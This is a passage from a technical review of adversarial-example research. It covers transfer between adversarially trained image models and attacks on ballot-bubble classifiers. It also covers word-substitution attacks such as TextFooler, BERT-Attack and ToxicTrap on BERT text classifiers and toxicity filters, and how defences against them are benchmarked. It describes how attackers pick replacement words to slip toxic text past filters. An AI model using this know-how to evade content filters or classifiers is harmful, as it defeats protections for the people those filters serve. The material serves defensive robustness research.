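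The advantage of building examples on hardened models also held between convolutional networks and transformers. The hardened transformer was 19.3% accurate on examples from hardened convolutional networks and 54.9% accurate on examples from standard ones. In the opposite direction, the figures were 23.8% and 49.4%.

These attacks were allowed a perturbation eight times as large as the one the targets had trained against. Awad and colleagues also attacked the hardened models directly, and PGD with a perturbation limit of 5 left the same eight architectures about 10% accurate. A transferred attack therefore needed roughly three times the perturbation to reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

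Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations from standard surrogates were just as large and much less effective. Their appearance may matter more. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) reported that examples built on a hardened CIFAR-10 model transferred best, including to other hardened models. It also observed that large perturbations built on such a model often resemble the attacker's target class. If a person would also see a different object, the image is no longer an adversarial example, and Awad and colleagues don't report checking this with human viewers.

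### Sensitivity maps and smaller perturbations

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object to large perturbations for a similar reason. Such changes, they argue, may damage the image so much that many models fail without sharing any weakness. Their main test limits changes to 4/255 and uses only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. They compared standard and hardened versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B.

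To measure whether two models are sensitive to the same changes, they reduce each model's gradient $G$ to a map with one entry per pixel value:

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |G_j|\le\tau\\ \mathrm{sgn}(G_j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\tau = 10^{-5}$. The similarity of two maps is the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over 100 images. Since every entry is 1, $-1$ or 0, the cosine for one image is

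$$\frac{\text{agreements}-\text{disagreements}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the non-zero entries in each map. Suppose that each map has 40,000 non-zero entries, and that 20,000 of these are in the same places. If 14,000 of the shared entries agree in sign and 6,000 disagree, the similarity is 0.2. If they split evenly, it is zero, even though both models are sensitive in the same places. The measure therefore tracks the sum that decides whether a PGD step transfers.

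Similarity was near zero between standard models and between standard and hardened ones, but consistently positive between hardened models, even across architectures. The non-zero entries in a standard model's map are scattered over the image like noise, so their signs match those of another model about half the time. Hardening makes a model depend less on most pixel values, and the remaining sensitivity is concentrated on the object, where Wang and colleagues found that the maps of different models align.

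Their transfer results fit this pattern. PGD examples built on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the hardened ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images, although the two models have the same architecture. Examples built on the hardened ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B fooled the hardened ResNet-50 on 6.8% to 7.4% of images. For this target, a surrogate with similar training worked better than one with the same architecture.

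They then compared PGD with OPS, the strongest of the attacks they tested that are designed to transfer. OPS transforms the image in various ways during the search, so that the result depends less on one surrogate. The figures are average success rates, and the last row is calculated from the results for each model:

| Test | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| From a standard ResNet-50 to other standard models | 2.8% | 14.3% |
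| From one hardened model to another | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Directly on a hardened model, with its own gradients | 30.2% | 10.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples transfer between hardened models because of the models' shared sensitivity, not because of the attack's design. If the surrogate's gradient signs already match the target's, special techniques can improve transfer less.

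The last row suggests another reason for the tie. OPS is much weaker than PGD at fooling hardened models directly, but it keeps about half of its success rate on other hardened models, while PGD keeps a fifth. Its design still seems to help examples transfer, but also to weaken the attack enough to cancel the benefit. The tie is therefore weaker evidence for shared sensitivity than the ResNet-50 comparison is.

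A success rate of 5.8% also falls far short of what the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, suggests. Transferred PGD examples succeeded on average 12% to 23% as often as a direct attack, depending on the target. The paper's most striking figure, an average of 80.4%, is for purifiers, which clean an image before passing it to a classifier. That result does not involve adversarial training, and all the purifiers passed their images to the same standard classifier.

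Among three hardened image encoders for a model that answers questions about pictures, transferred attacks came closer to matching direct ones, with rates of 6.0% to 11.8% for transfer and 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attack. But these encoders have the same architecture and feed the same language model.

### Do hardened models rely on the same features?

Both teams explain their results by the features that hardened models learn, meaning the patterns in an image that help predict its label. Standard training rewards any such pattern, including faint textures, and two networks can learn different ones. Adversarial training penalises reliance on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. The remaining patterns tend to be visible parts of the object, and different architectures rely on similar ones. An attack that disrupts them in one model is then likely to disrupt them in another.

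Awad and colleagues support this with images showing which pixels influenced the prediction. For a photograph of an ostrich, a hardened DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while a standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few such images illustrate the idea but do not test it.

A competing explanation attributes much of the effect to smoothness. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) argues that mildly hardened models make better surrogates because of a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Hardening makes a model smoother, much as it flattens the decision boundary, so a perturbation depends less on fine detail peculiar to the surrogate. But stronger hardening can make the surrogate's gradients less like the target's.

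Earlier results also favour mild hardening. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) used slightly robust surrogates for targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found a large gain for targeted attacks, but only a slight one when any wrong label counted.

Smoothness in the surrogate should help against any target. But Awad and colleagues found a much larger advantage against hardened targets, which suggests that something the surrogate and target share also matters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because standard surrogates already did well against standard targets, which left less room for improvement.

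Several results would count against shared features:

- Developers can smooth a model without adversarial examples, for instance by penalising large gradients. If examples from such a model transferred to hardened targets just as well, smoothness might be enough.
- If hardened models with dissimilar sensitivity maps fooled each other as often as those with similar maps, the shared sensitivity would not be doing the work.
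- If models hardened by very different methods showed no shared sensitivity, the cause would be a common training recipe, not robustness itself.

The last possibility is worth considering because the best transfer between hardened classifiers was from Swin-B to ViT-B (13.6% with PGD and 13.8% with OPS), and both models come from the same earlier paper on adversarial training. However, both are also transformers.

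### Ballot classifiers that passed the query tests

A study of voting machines shows why testers should use transferred examples even when direct attacks fail. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight models that classify ballot bubbles as blank or filled, then printed and scanned the altered images. Four of the models correctly classified every image from five query attacks.

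They also trained a surrogate on labels from each target and attacked the surrogate using its gradients. One version of the attack, which limits the total change over all pixels, reduced the accuracy of the same four models to between 52% and 69%. Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Two other versions left all four models at 99% or higher, so the attack's success depended on the type of perturbation as well as on transfer.

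In a separate test, Acharya and colleagues gave each model the images that a label-only attack had produced for the other models. ResNet20, one of the four with perfect scores, misclassified at most 1.0% of them, a low rate that still shows it is not perfectly robust. ProtoPNet-VGG16, another of the four, misclassified up to 21.6%. A third, a spiking version of VGG16, misclassified exactly half the images from every source. It may have given every image the same label, but the study does not explain the result.

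None of these eight models was adversarially trained. Acharya and colleagues did harden a ninth, but they report only query attacks on it, so the study gives no evidence about transfer between hardened models. When the images were not printed, the ninth model classified all of them correctly under three attacks and 77.4% under a fourth. The study does give evidence that a perfect score against attacks aimed at one model can miss errors that examples built on another model would reveal.

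*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing a model with both similar and dissimilar surrogates, but reports no experiments on this. For a hardened image classifier, the results above suggest that at least one surrogate should be hardened too.

### Uneven transfer between text models

Text models differ in tokenisation, the initial step of splitting input into whole words, pieces of words or single characters, whereas image classifiers usually have no such difference. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, found that the choice of tokenisation affects transfer more than architecture, word vectors or model size do.

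One study compared 63 models, all with standard training, under synonym-substitution attacks. For each target, it first measured transfer between two copies that differed only in their random starting weights, then changed one factor at a time and measured the difference from this baseline. For news items attacked with PWWS, the average difference was 28.6 percentage points for tokenisation, 19.7 for architecture, 8.5 for word vectors and 6.6 for model size. With a genetic search, the order was the same but the average difference for tokenisation was only 3.0 points, so the effect of tokenisation on transfer depends on the attack.

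Part of their results for PWWS on news items shows how uneven transfer is. The percentages are the shares of successful examples from one kind of model that also fooled another:

| Examples built on | Word-based target | Character-based target | BERT-type target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based models (GloVe vectors) | 50.3% | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| Character-based models | 23.3% | 38.6% | 18.6% |
| BERT-type models (mostly word pieces) | 32.9% | 32.8% | 39.6% |

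Transfer is also asymmetric, with examples built on BERT-type models fooling word-based models nearly twice as often as the reverse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few keywords affects them less. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* cites this asymmetry as a reason to combine spam detectors that use different tokenisation.

A synonym swap replaces one vector in a word-based model but can change several in a character-based one. Image classifiers work on a common grid of pixels, so researchers can compare their gradient signs pixel by pixel. Some of the alignment among hardened image models may depend on this common grid, which text models with different tokenisation lack.

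Still, text models share weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues derived word-replacement rules from examples that fooled groups of models, and some of the resulting texts fooled all 63 models. In one news item, the changes included replacing "President" with "Chairman". Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures partly to biases in the models' shared training data.

No published study seems to have tested whether hardened text models make better surrogates. Jin and colleagues and *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) each examined transfer and adversarial training in separate experiments. *BERT-ATTACK*'s word-substitution examples transferred between models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, but less well between text classifiers. The text research described in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) covers other influences on transfer, such as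 architecture and the use of several surrogates at once.

The missing experiment is a repeat of Awad and colleagues' comparison using text classifiers that differ in tokenisation. If shared features explain the image result, hardened text models should depend on the same words, and adversarial examples should transfer between them more often than between standard models. If tokenisation limited transfer as much as it does between standard models, a hardened surrogate would help an attacker only when its tokenisation resembled the target's.

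## Word-substitution attacks on adversarially trained text classifiers

Most tests of hardened text classifiers use word substitutions, usually to check whether training on one such attack protects against another. Researchers studied this mainly between 2021 and 2023, on models about the size of BERT, and Wang and Lin added a newer benchmark in 2025. The earlier results differ on how well the protection carries over. Much of the difference comes from how closely the test attack resembles the training attack, particularly in its source of replacement words.

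### Three sources of replacements

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger all use a greedy search with word ranking and differ mainly in the replacements they try.

TextFooler replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, considering only neighbours whose cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7. Ordinary word vectors put "good" close to "bad" because the two occur in similar sentences, so Jin and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. A word has the same neighbours in every text, so TextFooler in effect works from a fixed synonym list, and its checks on grammar and meaning only remove entries.

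BERT-Attack gets its candidate words from BERT instead of from such a list. The attacker runs their own copy of BERT on the text and takes its most probable words for each position, so the candidates for "sharp" in a review of a knife differ from those in a review of a comedy. BERT normally predicts hidden words, but the attacker leaves the original word visible so that the predictions reflect its meaning. *BERT-ATTACK* gives the example of "I like the cat", where "dog" would be just as plausible if "cat" were hidden. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attacker removes antonyms with a dictionary. If BERT splits a rare word into pieces, the attacker combines the predictions for each piece and keeps the combinations that BERT rates as most plausible. With 50 predictions for each of three pieces, there are 125,000 combinations to choose from.

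None of this requires querying the target. In the original tests on IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries per review. TextFooler needed more than twice as many queries for a slightly weaker result.

*TextBugger* (2018) describes successful attacks on commercial text-analysis services as well as on research models. In the version used by Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, the attacker may insert or delete a character, swap two neighbouring ones, substitute a look-alike, or use one of the five nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors. These invented examples show what each attack might try in place of "clever" in "a clever script":

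| Attack | Source of replacements | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest words in a fixed set of vectors | "smart", "shrewd" |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions for this position in this text | "neat", "decent" |
| TextBugger | Character edits and a few nearest words | "clevr", "c1ever", "smart" |

### Training on one attack and testing on others

Yoo and Qi give some of the most detailed evidence that hardening a model against one attack also helps protect it against others. Their training attack, A2T, needs little compute and takes synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors as TextFooler. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, for one pass over clean texts and three passes with A2T examples added, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The datasets were IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and SNLI,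 a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

They then attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Besides A2T itself, they used a variant that takes its replacements from a language model, and four published attacks. Of these, PWWS finds synonyms in the dictionary database WordNet, and PSO runs a particle swarm over words from a similar database, HowNet. These are the success rates against BERT before and after A2T training, in per cent:

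| Test attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| A2T with a language model | 76.6 → 61.7 | 37.7 → 33.2 | 47.1 → 42.5 | 77.9 → 76.7 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
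| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

Yoo and Qi report that the figures fell in all but five of 64 comparisons with the published attacks, across both models and both versions of the training attack. A2T training also raised BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 94.0% to 94.5%.

However, the gains were often small outside IMDB. On IMDB, the success rates of attacks not used in training fell by 14 to 27 percentage points. On the other three datasets, the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE fell by no more than about five points, and TextFooler's rose by two on Yelp. On SNLI, training on A2T reduced the success rate of its language-model variant by 1.2 points, while training on that variant reduced it by 40.8.

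TextFooler is the surprising case, because it uses the same vectors as A2T and also changes words greedily. The likely reason is that the two attacks have different limits. Yoo and Qi made A2T strict to keep its texts close to the originals, and it fooled the regular BERT on only 20.9% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, while TextFooler fooled it on 91.6%. So for at least 70% of the reviews, TextFooler found an adversarial example and A2T didn't, and a model trained with A2T had little chance to learn from such changes. The region $\mathcal{S}$ that a model trains on depends on how many words may change and how far the meaning may drift, as well as on the list of synonyms.

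A further test by Yoo and Qi shows that reusing old adversarial examples can make a defence look much stronger than it is. They collected 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the regular BERT. The hardened model classified 94.0% of them correctly, but when TextFooler attacked it directly, the attack succeeded on 66.0% of reviews.

Some of the protection may also come from training on more varied text, adversarial or not. Yoo and Qi trained other models on the output of SSMBA, an augmentation method that is not designed to fool the model. On IMDB, this reduced the success rate of the attack's language-model variant from 76.6% to 59.6%, slightly more than A2T training did. SSMBA did not outperform A2T training on the other datasets, and on Rotten Tomatoes it helped little or not at all.

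The effect of adversarial training also depends on the model. Training on language-model replacements raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 85.0% to 88.2% against BERT, but lowered it from 95.2% to 72.9% against RoBERTa, a bigger improvement than A2T training gave RoBERTa. No simple rule about matching sources of synonyms explains both results.

### Fresh examples in every batch

Another study from 2021 found much larger gains. It built on a white-box attack from *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020). A text classifier turns the whole text into a single vector, then assigns a label to that vector. Meng and Wattenhofer used DeepFool to find the nearest point of the decision boundary in this vector space, then chose the synonym that moved the text's vector farthest in that direction. The attacker can follow the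 boundary much as in an image attack, but only with access to the model's internals. Adversarial training helped against this attack, but that result doesn't show whether it helps against others.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, made a version fast enough to produce new adversarial examples for every batch of training texts. It follows the gradient of the loss and takes candidates from BERT, but keeps only those close to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors. After training BERT on this attack, they tested it with TextFooler and PWWS. Success rates are again before and after hardening:

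| Dataset | Average length in words | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44 | 87.6% → 25.1% | 63.6% → 26.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries) | 67 | 79.3% → 16.5% | 46.7% → 17.7% |
| Yelp | 177 | 94.3% → 52.4% | 97.0% → 62.7% |
| IMDB | 292 | 99.0% → 75.3% | 99.2% → 79.1% |

These are the best results for carry-over between word-substitution attacks in this group of studies, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Generating new examples in every batch may explain part of the difference from Yoo and Qi, who attacked a fifth of the training texts before each pass. The amount of training data may also matter, since Meng and colleagues list 560,000 Yelp reviews and Yoo and Qi used 30,000.

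The protection is weaker on the longer texts. A longer text has more words to change, which gives a search more combinations to try, but the task may also matter, since the short texts here are classified by topic and the long ones by sentiment. Both teams ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB and got similar results, with falls of 19 and 24 points.

The training attack and TextFooler also both accept only words that lie near the original in the counter-fitted vectors, so Meng and colleagues tested the model on an attack whose candidates probably overlapped heavily with those it had trained on. PWWS is more independent because it uses a separate dictionary, and the gains against it were smaller on all four datasets.

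### An unseen attack made of familiar edits

The most impressive figure for an unseen attack comes from Bespalov and colleagues, who studied toxic-language filters. Their attack, ToxicTrap, alters a toxic text until the filter rates it as harmless. It can change up to 10% of the words by inserting, deleting or swapping characters, substituting look-alike characters, or replacing a word with one of its 20 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. Against a BERT classifier that sorts tweets into harmless, offensive and hateful, it succeeded on 72.2% of the toxic tweets that the classifier had recognised.

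They then trained the classifier on five other attacks, which they had adapted to the same goal: TextFooler, TextBugger, A2T, PWWS and DeepWordBug. Although ToxicTrap was not among them, its success rate fell to 6.1%, compared with 11.2% after training on ToxicTrap itself.

This result is less surprising because every kind of edit in ToxicTrap had already appeared in training. The adapted TextBugger makes all four kinds of character edit, and the adapted A2T uses the same 20 nearest words. Only the combination of these edits with ToxicTrap's limits and its way of ranking words was new. ToxicTrap ranks words by replacing each one with an "unknown" marker and measuring the change in the score. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that an unseen attack may share patterns with the attacks used in training. Their result is good evidence that a model trained on several attacks can handle a new mixture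 of them, but it does not show whether the model can handle a kind of edit that was absent from training.

The tweets may also have been an easy case. Bespalov and colleagues trained two other filters, for comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, on ToxicTrap alone. After this training, ToxicTrap still succeeded on 60.3% and 71.7% of the comments, down from about 99%. The paper gives no results for training these filters on all five attacks.

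For the tweets, this broader training lowered the classifier's recall, averaged over the three classes, from 0.710 to 0.641. ToxicTrap attacks only toxic texts that the filter has caught, so the success rate excludes any that the filter misses without an attack. A person running the filter would want to know how many toxic tweets get through in total, which the 6.1% does not measure.

### Eleven defences under the same limits

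These studies set different limits for the attacker, so their figures are hard to compare. In 2021, Li and colleagues addressed this by testing eleven defences on BERT against the same attacks, using 1,000 test texts each from AG News and IMDB. An altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original on a sentence-comparison model. The limits on queries and changed words given earlier also applied. The attacker could try at most 50 replacements for each word, because Li and colleagues had found that larger numbers hardly reduced accuracy further.

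Most of the defences belong to the types introduced earlier. Data augmentation adds finished adversarial texts to the training set, and MixADA also trains on blends of examples. PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT shift the embeddings within a small ball, while DNE and ASCC train inside the hull of each word's synonyms. SAFER makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen synonyms and averages the model's outputs over them. RanMASK does the same with randomly hidden words. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AG News before the slash and IMDB after it:

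| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 92.1 | 19.1 / 10.3 | 23.5 / 5.3 | 27.2 / 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 / 91.9 | 38.6 / 19.0 | 43.3 / 16.1 | 42.9 / 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 / 91.9 | 37.5 / 19.0 | 36.4 / 11.5 | 39.1 / 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 / 93.2 | 24.8 / 26.0 | 26.7 / 18.9 | 39.4 / 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 / 93.0 | 31.6 / 29.4 | 32.9 / 22.9 | 43.9 / 21.7 |
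| TA-VAT | 94.8 / 93.0 | 31.0 / 28.2 | 34.2 / 22.8 | 45.0 / 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 / 92.0 | 31.8 / 19.2 | 36.3 / 12.7 | 42.4 / 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 / 90.4 | 28.7 / 28.0 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 42.4 / 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 / 87.8 | 28.2 / 19.4 | 37.0 / 14.1 | 32.7 / 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 / 91.5 | 31.8 / 39.5 | 41.2 / 40.0 | 39.3 / 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 / 92.3 | 37.9 / 22.0 | 45.0 / 18.0 | 49.5 / 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 93.2 | 51.5 / 45.3 | 55.9 / 42.9 | 41.8 / 39.9 |

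All eleven defences raised accuracy under all three attacks on both datasets. Only FreeLB++ under TextBugger still classified much more than half of the texts correctly, at 55.9%.

Training on real words may work better than the benchmark shows. The success rates that Meng and colleagues report imply that their hardened BERT kept about 71% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, compared with about 12% without hardening. Their attack ran under different limits, so the figure doesn't belong in the table, but it suggests that data augmentation as Li and colleagues ran it is a weak form of training on real words.

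### What FreeLB++ changes

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB, and the change is small. It no longer pulls the shifted embeddings back when they leave the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. If each step has length $\alpha$ and the search starts from the original vectors, the total shift after $t$ steps satisfies

$$\|\delta_t\| \le t\alpha$$

so the number of steps now limits the region. The original FreeLB used a very small ball, often with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and many synonyms lie outside a ball of that size. Accuracy on unaltered texts was best with five steps, but accuracy under attack kept improving up to 30, and Li and colleagues used 30 for AG News. With still more steps, both kinds of accuracy declined. Li and colleagues suggest that the shifted inputs had by then become too unlike the originals to be useful for training.

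On AG News, FreeLB++ had 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 31.6% for plain FreeLB. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ scored 41.8% and FreeLB 43.9%. FreeLB's small lead there could be chance, since an accuracy near 42% on 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But FreeLB++ had lost its 20-point lead and dropped from first to seventh among the eleven defences.

A separate experiment makes chance an unlikely explanation for the lost lead. As Li and colleagues enlarged FreeLB's ball from 0.01 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8%, while accuracy under BERT-Attack hardly changed, from 43.6% to 42.5%. Two other results count against the explanation that larger shifts reach more of TextFooler's synonyms but not the words that BERT proposes. Enlarging PGD's ball in the same way raised accuracy under BERT-Attack from 31.5% to 45.3%, and on IMDB, FreeLB++ nearly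 doubled FreeLB's accuracy under BERT-Attack, from 21.7% to 39.9%. Li and colleagues do not explain the exception on AG News.

They also write that FreeLB++ beat every other defence on IMDB by a large margin under all attacks. But under BERT-Attack it beat SAFER by only 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The ranking of the attacks also changes. In the original tests on AG News, BERT-Attack was stronger than TextFooler, reducing a regular BERT to 10.6% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for TextFooler. In the benchmark it was weaker, reducing accuracy to 27.2%, compared with 19.1% for TextFooler. The benchmark's limits are a plausible cause, since they may have ruled out more of BERT-Attack's successes. The altered news items in *BERT-ATTACK* had an average similarity score of 0.63, so many of them would not have met the benchmark's minimum of 0.84.

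### The unnamed attack behind the augmentation data

Data augmentation had the second-highest accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, at 38.6%, double that of the undefended model. On IMDB it raised accuracy from 10.3% to 19.0% under TextFooler and from 5.3% to 16.1% under TextBugger, but only from 5.8% to 7.4% under BERT-Attack.

This may be because the extra training texts came from an attack that used synonyms like TextFooler's, so BERT-Attack's replacements were new to the model. Li and colleagues do not name the attack that produced those texts or say whether they used the same one for every test. They say only that such a defence needs to know the attack in advance. The AG News results do not settle the question, because augmentation added 15.7 points under BERT-Attack, nearly as much as the 19.5 under TextFooler.

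This makes the data augmentation row hard to interpret. If TextFooler generated the training texts, 38.6% measures resistance to a familiar attack, and comparing it with FreeLB's 31.6% is unfair, because FreeLB uses no word substitutions in training. If another attack generated them, 38.6% would be some of the better evidence that training against one attack also protects against others.

### The defender's list and the attacker's

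SAFER, DNE and ASCC all rely on a table of synonyms, and in their original tests the attacker used the same table. Li and colleagues instead had attackers take synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors and defenders find theirs in ordinary GloVe vectors, a widely used set learned from how often words occur together.

To find out how much this mattered, they ran the three defences again on AG News with the attacker's table:

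| Defence | TextFooler, shared table | TextFooler, separate tables | TextBugger, shared table | TextBugger, separate tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Using separate tables lowered the defences' scores under TextFooler by between 11 and 16 points. An undefended BERT already scores 19.1%, so the improvement over that figure is more informative. SAFER's improvement shrank from 27.5 points to 12.7, DNE's from 25.8 to 9.6 and ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1. More than half of each defence's apparent improvement depended on the defender knowing which words the attacker would use.

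Using separate tables also changes how the defences rank. SAFER, DNE and ASCC would have come second, third and fourth under TextFooler with the shared table, all ahead of data augmentation, but with separate tables SAFER ties for fifth, DNE is ninth and ASCC tenth. A reader choosing a defence from the original papers would therefore have had good reason to prefer methods that do worse than simpler ones when the attacker picks the words.

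Researchers normally state the query budget and the share of words that may change, but the assumption that the attacker uses the defender's synonyms is easy to overlook because it is never reported as a number. The synonym table is part of both the training code and the attack code, and when researchers load the same word vectors for both, readers can't tell from the results. An attack with a different name and search method can therefore still try only replacements that the model has trained on.

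A small calculation shows why partial overlap helps less than one might expect. Suppose that half of the attacker's substitutes for every word are also in the defender's table. If the attacker changes one word, half of the possible alterations lie within the region the model trained on. If the attacker changes $k$ words, all the substitutes must be in the table, and the share falls to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

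which is 3% for five words. In the benchmark, the attacker could change up to 13 words of an average news item. The model may well classify many of the remaining alterations correctly, since some of the substitutes will resemble words that it knows, but the training did not require it to.

Li and colleagues found that 69.7% of the words in their defender's table also occurred in the attacker's vocabulary, and that for those words the attacker's table contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. They don't report the share of the attacker's substitutes that the defender trained on, which is the figure that matters for the defence.

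### How much of the loss comes from the list

A weakness of the experiment is that the two tables differ in quality as well as content. GloVe vectors place antonyms close together, so a defender who uses them trains the model to treat some antonyms as interchangeable. Part of the loss may therefore come from the defender's table being worse, rather than from its being different. Li and colleagues could have separated these effects by giving the defender a good table from an independent source, such as WordNet, while the attacker kept the counter-fitted vectors, but they did not try this.

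Yoo and Qi's results for IMDB come close to such a test, with the roles reversed. Their model, trained on synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors, improved by 19.0 points against TextFooler, which uses the same vectors, and by 16.6 points against PWWS, which uses WordNet. Switching to another good source of synonyms reduced the improvement only slightly. This is only one dataset, and on the other three neither attack became much less effective, but it suggests that the poor quality of the GloVe table may account for a fair part of what SAFER, DNE and ASCC lost.

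BERT-Attack provides another check because its candidates depend on the sentence, so no fixed table can match them. On AG News, DNE with its GloVe table beat the undefended model by 15.2 points under BERT-Attack and by 9.6 under TextFooler. SAFER with separate tables was also the second-best defence on IMDB under all three attacks. So the robustness of these methods does not come only from memorising a list. Li and colleagues attribute SAFER's robustness in part to averaging over many copies of a text. They averaged the copies' scores instead of taking a vote, because votes give a score-based attacker too little information to guide its search.

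Neither objection justifies relying on the original figures, because a defender who cannot see the attacker's table will lose some accuracy, whether from missing words or from bad ones. ASCC's developers reported 79.0% accuracy on IMDB with a shared table, while in the benchmark ASCC kept 19.4% under TextFooler. The model and the attack also differed, so the table accounts for only part of that gap.

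### When sharing the list is reasonable

There is still a good case for a shared list of synonyms when the aim is a guarantee. SAFER is a certified defence, which means it can prove for some inputs that no permitted alteration changes the label. Such a proof requires an exact list of the permitted synonyms, and publishing that list lets others check the claim. Testing with the same list then makes sense, because a single successful attack on a certified text would reveal an error in the proof or the code. It also allows a fair comparison between two certified methods, since neither can look better merely because its developers chose an easier list.

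This argument supports SAFER more than it supports DNE or ASCC. Li and colleagues class the latter two as empirical defences, meaning they offer no proof. The only evidence for them is accuracy under attack, and that evidence is much weaker when the attacker is confined to the defender's words. Even for SAFER, a certificate for one table does not cover an attacker who uses another.

RanMASK avoids the problem by hiding words at random. Its guarantee covers changes to a limited number of words, whatever the attacker replaces them with. On AG News, it had the highest accuracy of the eleven defences under BERT-Attack, at 49.5%. But hiding so many words reduced its accuracy on unaltered texts to 91.7%, the lowest in the benchmark for that dataset.

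Li and colleagues recommend that future studies assume the defender cannot see the attacker's list. For a certified defence, it would be more informative to report results with both shared and separate lists. The shared-list result shows how well the method works on the alterations it was designed for, while the separate-list result gives a better idea of its accuracy against an attacker who chooses their own words.

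## Extreme model confidence that makes an attack's search fail

Comparing two defences under the same attack assumes that the attack searches equally well on both models. A score-based search relies on the model's output probabilities, and some models return probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the attacker learns almost nothing from them. Accuracy under attack then rises, although adversarial examples are as common as before. Some methods of adversarial training cause this false robustness by accident.

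### Temperature and calibration

A classifier first computes a number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $l_1,\dots,l_C$ into probabilities:

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a higher one makes them more equal. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted label is the same at every temperature.

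A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Developers often calibrate a model by adjusting the temperature after training. They set aside some labelled texts and choose the temperature that minimises the average of $-\log P(c^*\mid x;T)$ over them, where $c^*$ is the correct label. This quantity is especially large when the model is confident and wrong.

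### The same search at two temperatures

With two labels, the probability depends only on the gap $g$ between their logits:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose that the review used earlier, "A charming film with a clever script", has a logit of 2.75 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". At a temperature of 1 this gives the probability of 0.94 in the earlier example. The table repeats part of that search and adds the probabilities at a temperature of 0.02:

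| What the attacker sends | Logit gap | "Positive" at $T=1$ | "Positive" at $T=0.02$ | "Negative" at $T=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 2.75 | 0.94 | 1.0000 | $1.9\times10^{-60}$ |
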